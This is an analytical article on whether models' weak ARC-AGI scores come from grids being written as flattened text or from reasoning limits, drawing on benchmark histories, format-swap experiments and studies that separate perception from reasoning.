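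People also have little practice at reading grids as digits, whereas models may have a lot. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the standard ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. A poor human score on digits would therefore not excuse a poor score from a model that had seen many such grids.

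The two sides also disagree about tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so a score with a coding harness measures the model and its tools together. *momom2's shortform* objects that refusing harnesses is like refusing chain of thought. ARC Prize partly agrees about the history, saying that chain of thought began as an outside harness before companies built it into their models, and it expects other general ideas to follow. It allows any tools that a company runs behind its API, where outsiders can't see them. Its rule therefore depends on who supplies the tools, so the same Python interpreter could be acceptable behind the API but not in an outside harness.

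ARC Prize now reports scores for two harnesses, a minimal one of its own and one that uses the provider's memory features. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. Some recent agents come close to what Chollet said a general system would do. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a winning agent that could view each board as an image or as text and chose between them as needed. Its developers found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that letting it improvise worked better. Astra wrote its own programs to read the boards, although someone else had to give it a place to run them.

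## The view that stronger models outgrow the limit

A third view is that flattened grids confuse only weaker language models. On this view, larger models with more training and more time to reason learn to cope with the same rows of digits, so they don't need a better input format. The main evidence is the history of scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the two benchmarks made of static grids.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

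Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only slightly over four years as models grew larger. According to ARC Prize, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Scores then rose sharply in December 2024 with the preview version of o3.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that people need about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025, it scored 2.9% at its medium setting, which the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), rounds to 3%. By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified was Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November 2026.

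| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, preview version | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation | – |
| April 2025 | o3, released version | 53% | 2.9% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% |

With two attempts allowed at each grid, GPT-6.2 Astra lost only 4.2 points on ARC-AGI-2 to reading and reasoning errors combined, or about five of the set's 120 puzzles. Even if writing grids as text held earlier models back, it did not permanently limit scores, at least for grids of up to 30 by 30 cells.

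Weaker models from the same autumn still fail often. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Inkling 2 Mini, whose names suggest that they differ mainly in size, scored 81.7% and 49.3% on ARC-AGI-2. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9%, less than o3 had a year and a half earlier. All these companies had access to the same public puzzles, so time alone doesn't explain the rise.

### The input format behind the scores

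The scores support this view only if the input format stayed the same while they rose. It seems to have stayed the same in the official runs. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize runs models on both benchmarks with the same open-source software. The model receives the puzzle and returns an answer grid, with no agent harness and, by default, no code execution or other tools. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the input as two-dimensional JSON arrays of integers, the bracketed format of the original puzzle files. The preview version of o3 accepted only text, so it can't have worked from a picture.

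Strong models may outgrow an awkward format partly by converting it into a better one. Nobody reformatted the grids for these models, but ARC Prize's figures for the preview version of o3 work out to about 56,000 tokens per attempt, enough to copy out a 30 by 30 grid about 30 times, even with a separator after every cell. Chollet and colleagues quote Claude Opus 4.5 planning to "verify the center point at row 9, column 15", so it was using coordinates that the input doesn't state. ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand in the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

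Scores from ARC Prize's yearly competition are weaker evidence about how well models read grids, because entrants can process the grids however they like. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that the best score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that did well on the public leaderboard and scored 87.22. Its agents write and test programs that transform the grids, so the model has less need to find cells in a line of text.

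### Better reading and better reasoning

o3's results seem at first to show that reasoning was the problem. The released version solved 53% of ARC-AGI-1 but 2.9% of ARC-AGI-2. Both benchmarks use the same format, so if o3 could read the grids in the first, it should have been able to read them in the second.

But a harder puzzle may also require reading the grid more often. Suppose all of o3's failures came from misreading a cell, and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require 5.6 times as many correct readings. Its score would then fall from 53% to 0.53^5.6, or about 2.9%. People take ten times as long on these puzzles, so a factor of 5.6 isn't absurd. o3 probably made some reasoning errors, but these two scores don't prove it.

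Models that answer without first working through a problem provide better evidence. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest models of this kind still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of growth in size and training data. Larger models and more training were therefore not enough without longer reasoning. ARC Prize similarly argued in 2024 that more computation would not have brought GPT-4 to o3's level.

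Extra reasoning can also improve the score of a fixed model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself and 54% with software from the company Poetiq, according to Chollet and colleagues. The software has the model revise its solution repeatedly in response to feedback. The model's weights did not change, so it had not learned to read grids better. But testing a rule on the worked examples can expose a misread cell as well as a bad idea, so the gain could come from correcting either kind of error.

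### Practice on similar puzzles

Models may also have improved because they were trained on similar puzzles. OpenAI had trained the preview version of o3 on ARC puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues found a sign that Gemini 3 Deep Think's training had included ARC data too, because the model used ARC's colours for the numbers 3 and 6 although the prompt didn't give them.

The model can't have worked out this code from the puzzle, because the colours are paired with integers arbitrarily. Even if it had guessed that the integers stood for ARC's ten colours, there would still have been 90 ways to assign two different colours to 3 and 6. Chollet and colleagues infer that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. They believe models now overfit to both benchmarks, "accidentally or intentionally", but they can't say how much this raises the scores. The code is public, so Gemini could also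 have learned it from articles about ARC without practising on many puzzles.

Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this kind of overfitting. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could ask a model to invent new puzzles of the same type, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, few test puzzles would be truly new to the model. The foundation believes something like this has happened, but its evidence is indirect.

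NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, used such methods to score 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set with a small model of 4 billion parameters. The team trained the model on large numbers of artificial puzzles it had generated and on the examples in each test puzzle. The released version of o3, which was not trained directly on ARC, had scored 2.9% on a different set that year. NVARC also beat a team that scored 16.5% with a model rebuilt to take account of two dimensions. NVARC had started from that team's older system, so built-in handling of rows and columns was evidently not essential for winning.

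ARC Prize checks for overfitting by comparing scores on its public and semi-private puzzles. A model that had memorised the public puzzles would do much better on them than on the semi-private ones. But practice on millions of similar puzzles would raise both scores, so the comparison might not reveal this kind of overfitting.

If practice explains much of the rise, the third view is right in a narrow sense, because training removed the obstacle without a new format. But a model that has seen millions of ARC arrays may have learned to read that format in particular. It might still lose track of positions in a grid written another way, much as Nishat and colleagues' small models did badly on large grids until those models were trained on large grids.

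### Heavy formats in a model's answer

Research on answer formats also suggests that strong models handle them better. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked four models to solve 100 hard competition maths problems, first in ordinary written steps and then in JSON, with separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the result. To test whether the long instructions were lowering scores, Fan also asked for the same content in prose. Because the study changed the output and not the input, it supports the third view only by analogy.

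| Model | Written steps | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | – | 44.0% |

On easy school maths, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points. On the hard problems, it barely changed Sonnet's score but severely lowered those of Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

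Haiku lost points mainly because about half of its JSON answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, and its score recovered to 84.0% when Fan raised the limit to 8,192. Running out of tokens has little to do with how a model reads a grid. GPT-4o-mini is a better parallel, because it never hit the limit and barely improved with a higher one. Fan attributes its loss to formatting and reasoning competing for the same limited capacity. When GPT-4o-mini could reason freely first and write the JSON afterwards, it regained 87% of what it had lost. Working out rows and columns from a line of digits might compete with finding a puzzle's rule in the same way.

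A model's ordinary score doesn't reliably predict how much a change of format will lower it. Sonnet and Haiku scored almost the same when they answered in written steps, but Haiku's score fell 36 points with JSON. On the 77 problems that both solved, Sonnet needed a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. Fan takes this as a sign that Sonnet had more spare capacity.

Sonnet scored only 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the JSON test, which makes its earlier result less certain. Fan blames a change in the service that runs the model. But Sonnet's scores with plain written steps and simpler JSON layouts stayed stable, so the more complex layout may have been part of the cause.

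Fan also doubts that the strongest models are immune. On 133 problems from the AIME, a difficult maths competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a difference of seven problems. With extended thinking, the gap narrowed to 2.3 points. Both gaps are small enough to be chance. If they are real, a heavy format still lowers a stronger model's score, but only on harder problems, so a test that is easy for the model will not show the effect.

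### Results that would count against the view

A format gap that persists in the strongest models would most directly challenge this view. To test for one, researchers could give GPT-6.2 Astra the same ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the standard format and in altered ones, such as column by column, with unfamiliar symbols instead of digits, or without brackets. Its score is already too high for a better format to help much, but a worse format could still lower it a lot. If it did, the model would have learned to handle one format without outgrowing the general problem.

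Shuffling the integers would test more specifically for practice with ARC's usual colour code. If 3 became 7 and 6 became 1 throughout a puzzle, the colours would change but the rule would nearly always stay the same. A model that depended on the usual code would do worse, while the score of one that had become better at reading grids should barely change.

The view also predicts that format gaps will shrink in stronger models for other inputs, such as tables and graphs. If they shrank only for ARC grids, practice on those grids would be the more likely reason. But outside ARC's usual format, leading models of 2026 made mistakes when Wen and colleagues asked them to copy long, repetitive strings, and others lost track of black squares in Levental's images. Neither experiment compared weak and strong models over several years, so these errors may also be becoming less common.

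Testing larger grids would also be useful. A model that reads 30 by 30 grids almost perfectly might fail again at 100 by 100, even if the rule were no harder. In that case, the limit would still exist, but stronger models would reach it only on larger grids, where they lose track of positions.

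## Static grid puzzles: what changes when the same puzzle is written differently

Rewriting a puzzle without changing its content should raise a model's score if flattened text is holding the model back, but should make little difference if the model can't find the rule. Since 2023, researchers have tested this on static ARC puzzles by turning grids on their side, listing the objects in them, adding pictures, and building models that keep track of rows and columns. Most of these changes affected the scores, but some also gave the model extra help or extra attempts.

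### Puzzles turned on their side

The largest effect comes from an early experiment in which Xu's team gave GPT-4 three types of puzzle that required it to fill, move or pile up objects. Each type had 50 puzzles with horizontal objects and 50 with the objects turned by 90 degrees. Writing a turned grid row by row is the same as writing the original column by column, apart from the direction, so the comparison is close to a paired test of format.

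| Puzzle type (50 each way) | Text grid, horizontal | Text grid, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

When the puzzles were written as text grids, GPT-4 solved 90 of the 150 horizontal ones and 1 of the 150 vertical ones. The vertical rules are no more complicated, so the gap can't be due to a general inability to find such rules. But GPT-4 also had to write its answers row by row, so this test, like Bober-Irizar's enlarged puzzles, can't separate trouble with reading from trouble with writing. When a separate program listed the objects for it, GPT-4 solved about as many vertical puzzles as horizontal ones.

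GPT-4's score also depended on punctuation. On 50 of the easiest ARC puzzles, it solved 5 when the digits formed unbroken strings and 11 when a vertical bar separated them. Its best score with a text grid was 13, when colour words replaced the digits and the prompt included two worked examples.

### Puzzles with only one row

Losing the second dimension doesn't seem to be GPT-4's only problem, because it also fails most puzzles that have just one dimension. Xu's team built a set of these called 1D-ARC, with 50 puzzles of each of 18 types. Every grid is a single row, and the rules are simple, such as moving a block or filling a gap. GPT-4 solved 374 of the 900 puzzles, or 42%.

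GPT-4 solved 33 of the 50 puzzles that moved a block by one cell, but only 12 of the 50 that moved it by three. Moving a block three cells is hardly a more difficult rule than moving it one, so GPT-4 probably lost count in long runs of identical cells. When it was given a list of objects with their coordinates, it solved 49. The way the puzzle was written caused these failures, but the loss of a second dimension did not.

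GPT-4 still failed other puzzles when it received object lists. In one type of puzzle, the new colour of an object depends on whether its size is odd or even. Although the list states the size, GPT-4 solved fewer of these puzzles with the list (13) than without it (16). On puzzles about mirror images, the list raised the number solved only from 10 to 13. These failures look like reasoning errors, although they are a small part of the total. Over all 18 types, object lists raised the number of solved puzzles from 374 to 757.

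### What an object list gives away

GPT-4 solved 23 of the 50 easy ARC puzzles with object lists, up from 13. Supporters of the first view cite this near doubling, but it overstates what a new format alone can do. The lists came from ARGA, a program that solves ARC puzzles by searching through combinations of 15 hand-written functions, and Xu's team had chosen the 50 puzzles because ARGA could solve them. ARGA can also split a grid into objects in several ways. For each puzzle, the team used the split that ARGA rated best for finding the solution, so the list also showed GPT-4 which objects mattered.

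On all 400 puzzles in the ARC training set, the lists raised the number solved only from 81 to 97. The 50 easy puzzles appear to belong to this set. If so, the number solved among the other 350 rose only from 68 to 74. ARGA's lists were much less useful on puzzles it couldn't solve itself.

The lists also changed what GPT-4 had to write, because it apparently answered in objects too instead of producing every cell. More information didn't always help. When the team added the relations between objects to its best-performing list, GPT-4 solved 16 puzzles, down from 23.

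Xu's team also checked GPT-4's explanations for its correct answers. They judged 20 of 23 explanations correct with object lists, but only 3 of 13 with text grids. For 7 of those 13 puzzles, GPT-4 gave no explanation, and the team counted these as incorrect. Half of the six explanations it did give were right. The missing explanations weaken the evidence that the better format led to better reasoning.

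### Transposed copies and extra attempts

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee gave models transposed copies of the puzzles, which change the order of the cells without revealing which ones form an object. They also gave each model a copy of each puzzle rotated by 90 degrees. With these copies, GPT-4 went from 59 to 85 solved puzzles on the easier set of 400, and from 15 to 32 on the harder set. LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, went from 18 to 37 on the easier set and from 5 to 13 on the harder one.

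The lower figures come from one attempt at each puzzle and the higher ones from three. Three attempts at the original puzzles might also have solved more than one attempt did, but the study doesn't report that comparison. The gain therefore includes any benefit from the extra attempts as well as any from the new order.

### Nine formats for the same grid

In *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, Wen and colleagues compared nine formats more systematically, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four of the formats were text. For a small grid, they look like this:

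```
Rows         Columns      ASCII      JSON

R1: 003      A: 000       0 0 3      [[0,0,3],[0,5,0],[0,0,0]]
R2: 050      B: 050       0 5 0
R3: 000      C: 300       0 0 0
```

The other five were images at different resolutions. Each coloured cell had its spreadsheet coordinate, such as B2, printed inside it.

The researchers first tested description alone, asking the model to describe the objects in one grid from each of five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and say where they were. A language model then extracted the coordinates from each description, and the researchers compared them with the real grid. Each object's error was the number of cells that the description missed or invented, divided by the object's true number of cells. The researchers multiplied each error by the object's importance to the puzzle and subtracted the results from 100. A description with many invented cells could score below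 zero.

| Format | Average score | Lowest score on any puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 86.0 | 30.0 |
| Columns | 78.3 | 21.7 |
| ASCII | 73.5 | −11.7 |
| Rows | 70.6 | 5.0 |
| Best image format (768 × 768 pixels) | 60.2 | 6.1 |
| Worst image format (16 × 16 pixels per cell) | 42.7 | −66.1 |

JSON beat the runner-up by about 8 points, but the two formats tied at 100 on three of the five puzzles. Most of the gap comes from a single puzzle, on which JSON scored 100 and columns scored 70. On that puzzle, the column format led the model to place two dots one row too high, and each dot was worth 15 points. (Under the published formula, a misplaced dot should cost 30 points, because it counts as one missed cell and one invented cell, so the actual scoring seems to have been more lenient.)

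Scores also varied between repeated runs. The researchers ran another image setting twice, and it scored 90 and then 50 on one puzzle, and −33 and then 45 on another. The averages of the two runs differ by about 4 points, half the gap between JSON and columns. With only five puzzles, the ranking of the text formats could easily change if the tests were repeated.

The errors may be more informative than the ranking. When the grid was written as rows, the model tended to get the row right and the column wrong by one, and with columns, the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the text, but miscounting would explain both patterns, because the labels gave the model the coordinate it got right and it had to count along an unbroken string of digits for the other. Miscounting would also fit GPT-4's trouble with moving a block by three cells in 1D-ARC. JSON has no labels,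 but it separates every digit with a comma, which makes cells easier to count.

### Text and images together

Wen and colleagues then tested whether better descriptions led to better solutions. The model wrote instructions for solving a puzzle and then applied them, and its score was the share of cells that matched the correct grid. The median score was 0.69 when the model received rows, columns, JSON and an image together. When it received only one format, the three text formats averaged 0.51 and the image reached 0.42.

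All of these results come from one puzzle, and even a score of 0.69 is far from solving it. The image may also explain less of the gain than it seems to, because the best prompt contained four versions of the puzzle and the others contained one. The study also lists rows, columns and JSON without an image among the best combinations, but it doesn't give the median for that combination. Rows and columns together did worst, at about 0.33, partly because one badly mistaken set of instructions affected about half of the results.

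Adding an image is different from replacing the text with one. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that giving models ARC grids only as images lowered scores compared with text alone. This fits the low scores for images in the description test, even with printed coordinates.

### Format gaps in newer models

The best recent evidence on general models comes from a solver for ARC-AGI-2 that uses versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude Opus. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that poor grid formats reduced performance by about 10% compared with comma-separated values. Lists of coordinates for individual cells did much worse. The gap is far smaller than the one between GPT-4's horizontal and vertical puzzles, as the third view would predict, but the two experiments changed different things. The paper describes the worst formats as "difficult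 for LLMs to produce", so at least part of the loss probably occurs when the model writes its answer.

*Stuck in the Matrix* also found no significant improvement from coordinates when it rewrote word-search grids as lists of rows, columns and values. Removing the spaces between letters made accuracy fall more steeply as the grids grew, although the same change had helped models name the quadrant containing an X in a similar-looking grid.

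If coordinates alone don't help, as these results suggest, GPT-4 may have gained from Xu's object lists mainly because they grouped cells into objects. This is only a plausible explanation, because the models and tasks were different.

The output format could also affect scores if strict marking denied models credit for writing the right grid in the wrong notation. Beger and colleagues checked this by accepting answers with extra brackets, commas or slashes, which made little difference to their overall results.

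### One answer scored from several views

The product-of-experts solver by Franzen and colleagues gives a better idea of how much a model's judgement depends on how a puzzle is written. The team trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on ARC puzzles and cut its vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64, so that neighbouring digits could no longer merge into one token. They didn't test the solver without this change, so nobody knows how much it contributed.

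For each puzzle, the solver makes 16 versions, or views. It uses each of the eight ways to turn or mirror a grid twice, with different colours and a different order of examples. The model proposes answers from these views. It then calculates how probable each answer is in 16 new views, and the solver multiplies the results:

score(s) = P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × P₁₆(s)

Here, Pⱼ(s) is the probability the model gives answer s when it reads and writes the puzzle in view j. Multiplying these probabilities penalises an answer that the model finds unlikely in even one view. Suppose a wrong answer has probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01 in three views, and the right answer has 0.3 in each. Averaging would favour the wrong answer, by 0.40 to 0.30, but multiplying favours the right one, by 0.027 to 0.0036.

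Franzen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to combine views. Let P be the true probability distribution over answers. Let P̄ be the combined estimate, which is the geometric mean of the m views, divided by a constant Z so that it adds up to one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far an estimate is from P. Then

KL(P‖P̄) = (1/m) Σⱼ KL(P‖Pⱼ) + log Z.

Z equals 1 if all the views agree and is less than 1 otherwise, so log Z is never positive. The combined estimate is therefore at least as good as the average view by this measure, and its advantage grows as the views disagree more.

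The researchers added the parts of the solver one at a time and measured the score on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

| Version of the solver | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained model, two answers per puzzle | 18.3% |
| Plus training on each test puzzle's own examples | 44.5% |
| Plus one answer from each of 16 views | 62.5% |
| Plus scoring the answers across 16 new views | 67.6% |
| Plus a search for all answers above 9% probability | 71.6% |

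The rise from 44.5% to 62.5% has the same weakness as Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's result, because the model gets more attempts as well as more views. The next step isolates the effect of the views better, because the candidate answers come from the same procedure and only the way of choosing between them changes. If the model gave each answer the same probability in every view, multiplying the probabilities across views would not change the ranking. The gain of 5.1 points therefore shows that the model's probabilities still depended on how the puzzle was written, even though its training had included turned, mirrored and recoloured puzzles.

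But the views also change the colours and the order of the examples, so the gain isn't due to rows and columns alone. Some of it may also come from the order in which the model writes its answer. It starts at the top left, where the right digit may depend on parts of the grid it hasn't worked out yet, and turning the grid lets it start from another corner. Later solvers use the method on a larger scale. *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge* (2026) describes one that typically makes 40 to 80 views of each puzzle.

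### Solvers that keep rows and columns

Other researchers avoided flattened text by building solvers that treat the grid as an image. ViTARC, the image transformer by Li and colleagues, improved from 18% to 66% when it received two-dimensional positions and markers for the edges of the grid. Both versions gave every cell its own token, so the difference can't be explained by cells being merged into shared tokens.

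A better explanation is that the plain version had no fixed layout, because it listed the cells of each grid in order and added the padding at the end. Counting from zero, position 12 is then row 2, column 2 in a grid 5 cells wide, but row 1, column 4 in a grid 8 cells wide. The model often produced grids of the wrong size. Li and colleagues instead padded every grid to the same height and width before flattening it, so each position corresponded to the same row and column in every grid. They call this a key driver of the improvement. Removing the markers for line ends and grid edges lowered the score by only 4.6 points.

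They then raised the score to 75% by letting the model adjust how much weight it gave to positions, adding a signal for the distance between cells, and numbering the objects. The numbering resembles Xu's lists, since an image-processing program found the objects. The distance signal helped more than the numbering.

ViTARC doesn't have to work out a new rule from a few examples, which is what makes ARC hard. Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 400 puzzles on about a million examples of that puzzle's rule, whereas a normal solver sees about three. In a test on ten puzzles, the average score was 73% with a million examples but 0.5% with half a million. ViTARC therefore shows that layout affects whether a small network can learn a known rule, but not whether layout affects finding a new one.

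VARC, by Hu and colleagues, does work on new puzzles. It places each grid on a larger canvas and learns to turn the input image into the output image. The model has 18 million parameters and learns only from ARC data, including further practice on the examples in each test puzzle. Hu and colleagues also built it up step by step, and tested it on the same public evaluation set that Franzen and colleagues used:

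| Version of VARC | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 26.8% |
| Plus two-dimensional positions | 32.8% |
| With rotary two-dimensional positions instead | 43.0% |
| Plus 2 by 2 patches on a larger canvas | 45.4% |
| Plus training on shifted grids | 48.3% |
| Plus training on enlarged grids | 54.5% |

This model combined with a second type of image network scored 60.4%, about the same as the average person. On ARC-AGI-2, the model alone scored 8.3% and the combination scored 11.1%.

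Going from the plain transformer to rotary two-dimensional positions added 16.2 points, but this changed both the number of dimensions and the encoding method. The second dimension alone seems to have added 6.0 points to the plain model. The cleaner comparison is in the finished model, where going back to one-dimensional positions lowered the score by only 3.5 points. The loss may have been this small because the canvas is fixed, which lets a single number identify both row and column.

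VARC is also sensitive to how a puzzle is presented. With one attempt per puzzle, it scored 35.9% from a single view and 49.8% from a majority vote over 510 views, which differed in details such as the size and placement of the grid. A model that does not read flattened text can therefore also give inconsistent answers to equivalent puzzles.

The product-of-experts solver scored 11 points higher than the best version of VARC, although it reads and writes each grid as a single sequence of tokens. It is also about 100 times larger and started from a model pretrained on a lot of other text, so the comparison doesn't show that text is the better format. The results are also weak evidence about general models, which, unlike these specialised solvers, aren't trained on each test puzzle's examples before answering.

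## Whether reading can be separated from reasoning

When a new format changes a model's score, the model may have misread the original grid or struggled to work with it. Some researchers have tried to separate these causes by having one model read and another reason, or by telling a model exactly what a picture contains. They found that misreading causes many failures. But some failures involve both misreading and faulty reasoning, or arise only when the model has to read and reason at once, so the share blamed on reading depends partly on how researchers count these cases.

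### Describing one picture at a time

Wang and colleagues divided a solution into four steps of reading and reasoning, and they test the reading steps with a two-stage method. In the first stage, a model describes each image in words without seeing the others. Because it never sees an input together with its output, its descriptions can't reveal how one turns into the other. In the second stage, a model receives the images and the descriptions and solves the puzzle.

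The experiments used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC has ARC-style puzzles on small grids. In Bongard-LOGO, the model sees drawings that share a concept and drawings that lack it, and has to say which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the model sees which objects make a board light up and has to predict what the board will do with other combinations. The weaker model was GPT-4o on the first two sets and LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, on ACRE.

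| Setup | Mini-ARC | Bongard-LOGO | ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, images only | 8.05% | 62% | 22% |
| Weaker model with its own descriptions | 20.13% | 73% | 34.5% |
| Weaker model with a stronger model's descriptions | 31.54% (o1), 32.89% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 80% (o1) | 82.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Stronger model, images only | 52.03% (o1), 34.22% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 78% (o1) | 93% (GPT-4o) |

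Most of the gain came from the text descriptions alone. When the second stage received them without the images, GPT-4o scored 70% on Bongard-LOGO and LLaVA-1.5 scored 32% on ACRE.

The ACRE result is the strongest evidence for a reading problem. LLaVA-1.5 solved most of these puzzles once GPT-4o had described the pictures to it, so it must have reasoned well enough for them. On Mini-ARC, however, GPT-4o still failed about 80% of the puzzles with its own descriptions and about two thirds with those of stronger models. Working alone, o1 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o did with o1's descriptions. Wang and colleagues suspect that o1 had trained on Mini-ARC, but better reasoning could also explain the gap.

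They did not try the reverse swap, in which the weaker model describes and the stronger one solves. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) tests both directions with a method called PARA, which measures how many of a model's failures stronger perception would fix if the model kept its own reasoning, and how many stronger reasoning would fix if it kept its own perception. The two groups can overlap, because either change might fix the same failure. The paper therefore calls its results "recoverable headroom" and doesn't label a benchmark as a test of either perception or reasoning.

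### Counting only the first mistake

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on 50 puzzles each from Mini-ARC and ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO. They assigned every failure to the first step that went wrong.

| Puzzles and setup | Solved | Reading errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, images only | 6 | 39 | 5 |
| Mini-ARC, own descriptions | 13 | 24 | 13 |
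| Bongard-LOGO, images only | 62 | 32 | 6 |
| Bongard-LOGO, own descriptions | 73 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE, images only | 12 | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE, own descriptions | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions | 41 | 0 | 9 |

With images only, reading errors make up 103 of the 120 failures, or 86%. But the counting method is biased towards reading errors, because it counts a failure as a reading error even when the model would also have failed at reasoning. Suppose a model misreads half of 100 puzzles and, independently, would fail to find or apply the puzzle's rule in half of them even if it read them correctly. Reading and reasoning are then equally weak. The model solves 25 puzzles, and the method counts 50 failures as reading errors and only 25 as reasoning errors. With perfect reading, the model would still fail 50 puzzles.

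Something like this happened on Mini-ARC. Descriptions removed 15 reading errors, but GPT-4o solved only seven more puzzles because it made eight more reasoning errors. With images only, it read 11 of the 50 puzzles correctly and solved six of those. With descriptions, it read 26 correctly and solved 13. In both setups, it made reasoning errors on about half the puzzles it read correctly, so with perfect reading it might have solved about 25 of the 50. This estimate is rough, because the puzzles it read correctly may also have been the easier ones.

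The same figures still suggest that reading was the greater obstacle. With images only, perfect reasoning could have raised the number solved from six to 11 at most, while perfect reading might have raised it much further. So Wang and colleagues seem to be right that reading mattered more on Mini-ARC, but 86% overstates what improved reading alone would have achieved.

### Where reading ends

It isn't always clear whether a model has misread a grid or reasoned badly about it. In the paper's example of a reading error, a model wrote that an output grid kept the 3s in their original positions, when they had moved. Wang and colleagues say that the model misperceived the grid. But a solver also compares an input with its output to look for a rule, so someone else might call this a bad guess at the rule.

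Other studies draw the line between reading and reasoning differently. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures of 24 models on visual puzzles and attributes 53% to perception, 41% to "latent inference" and 5% to abstract reasoning. Latent inference appears to mean working out what a picture implies but doesn't show. If that counts as reasoning, reasoning's share of the same failures rises from 5% to 46%.

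A model's written account may also differ from what it did. *VRIQ* (2026) asks models to describe a puzzle and then solve it in the same response, but warns that a reasoning model may have worked on the problem before writing the description. The paper therefore treats its labels as diagnostic signals and doesn't claim that they causally separate perception from reasoning.

Descriptions can also give away part of the solution. For Mini-ARC, Wang and colleagues prompted for the shapes and locations of objects and any other patterns. Like Xu's object lists, such a description can point out which objects matter.

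A description can introduce errors as well. The paper prints one for this grid, in which the position of the 4 within its 2 by 2 block determines how far the shape made of 3s turns:

```
00000
33000
00300
00011
00041
```

The description puts the pair of 3s in row 0, but the pair is in row 1, counting from zero. It gives the position of the 4 as (3,4), which is correct only if the column comes first, but elsewhere it names the row first. A solver that read (3,4) as row 3, column 4 would put the 4 in the wrong corner of its block and might infer the wrong rotation.

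### How far the result applies to flattened grids

Wang and colleagues describe their inputs as images, which is the main limitation of their work for the question of flattened text. ARC Prize gives models digits instead, and o3 did far better on ConceptARC with digits than with pictures. Trouble reading pictures therefore can't directly explain a low score on the official test.

The Mini-ARC experiment may be an exception. In its prompt, 0 is defined as the background and other values as colours, and the model's printed description refers to cells by value. A model that saw only coloured squares could hardly have referred to these values unless it knew ARC's colour code. The model may therefore have received the digits as well as the picture, or instead of it, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

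GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are also old models. Current ones read pictures better but still make basic mistakes. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests many separate visual abilities, counting has the lowest average score. Models got only 16.0% of the counting questions right in at least one of three attempts. Progress is also uneven. For example, GPT-6 Astra does worse than Qwen-3.8-Max at recognising colours.

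### Failures that are neither reading nor reasoning

A model can read a picture correctly, reason correctly from the facts in it, and still fail when it has to do both at once. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, measured how often this happens with a method called StateLens. (This is a different team from the one behind the two-stage method.) They asked the same model about each chart in three ways:

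- **Extract:** the model gives the facts that the question requires, such as the heights of two bars.
- **Solve:** the model receives the correct facts without the picture and works out the answer.
- **Direct:** the model answers from the picture.

For example, a model may correctly read two bars on a chart as 37 and 52, and correctly add 37 and 52, but give the wrong sum when asked to add the bars directly from the chart. The researchers call this a composition failure.

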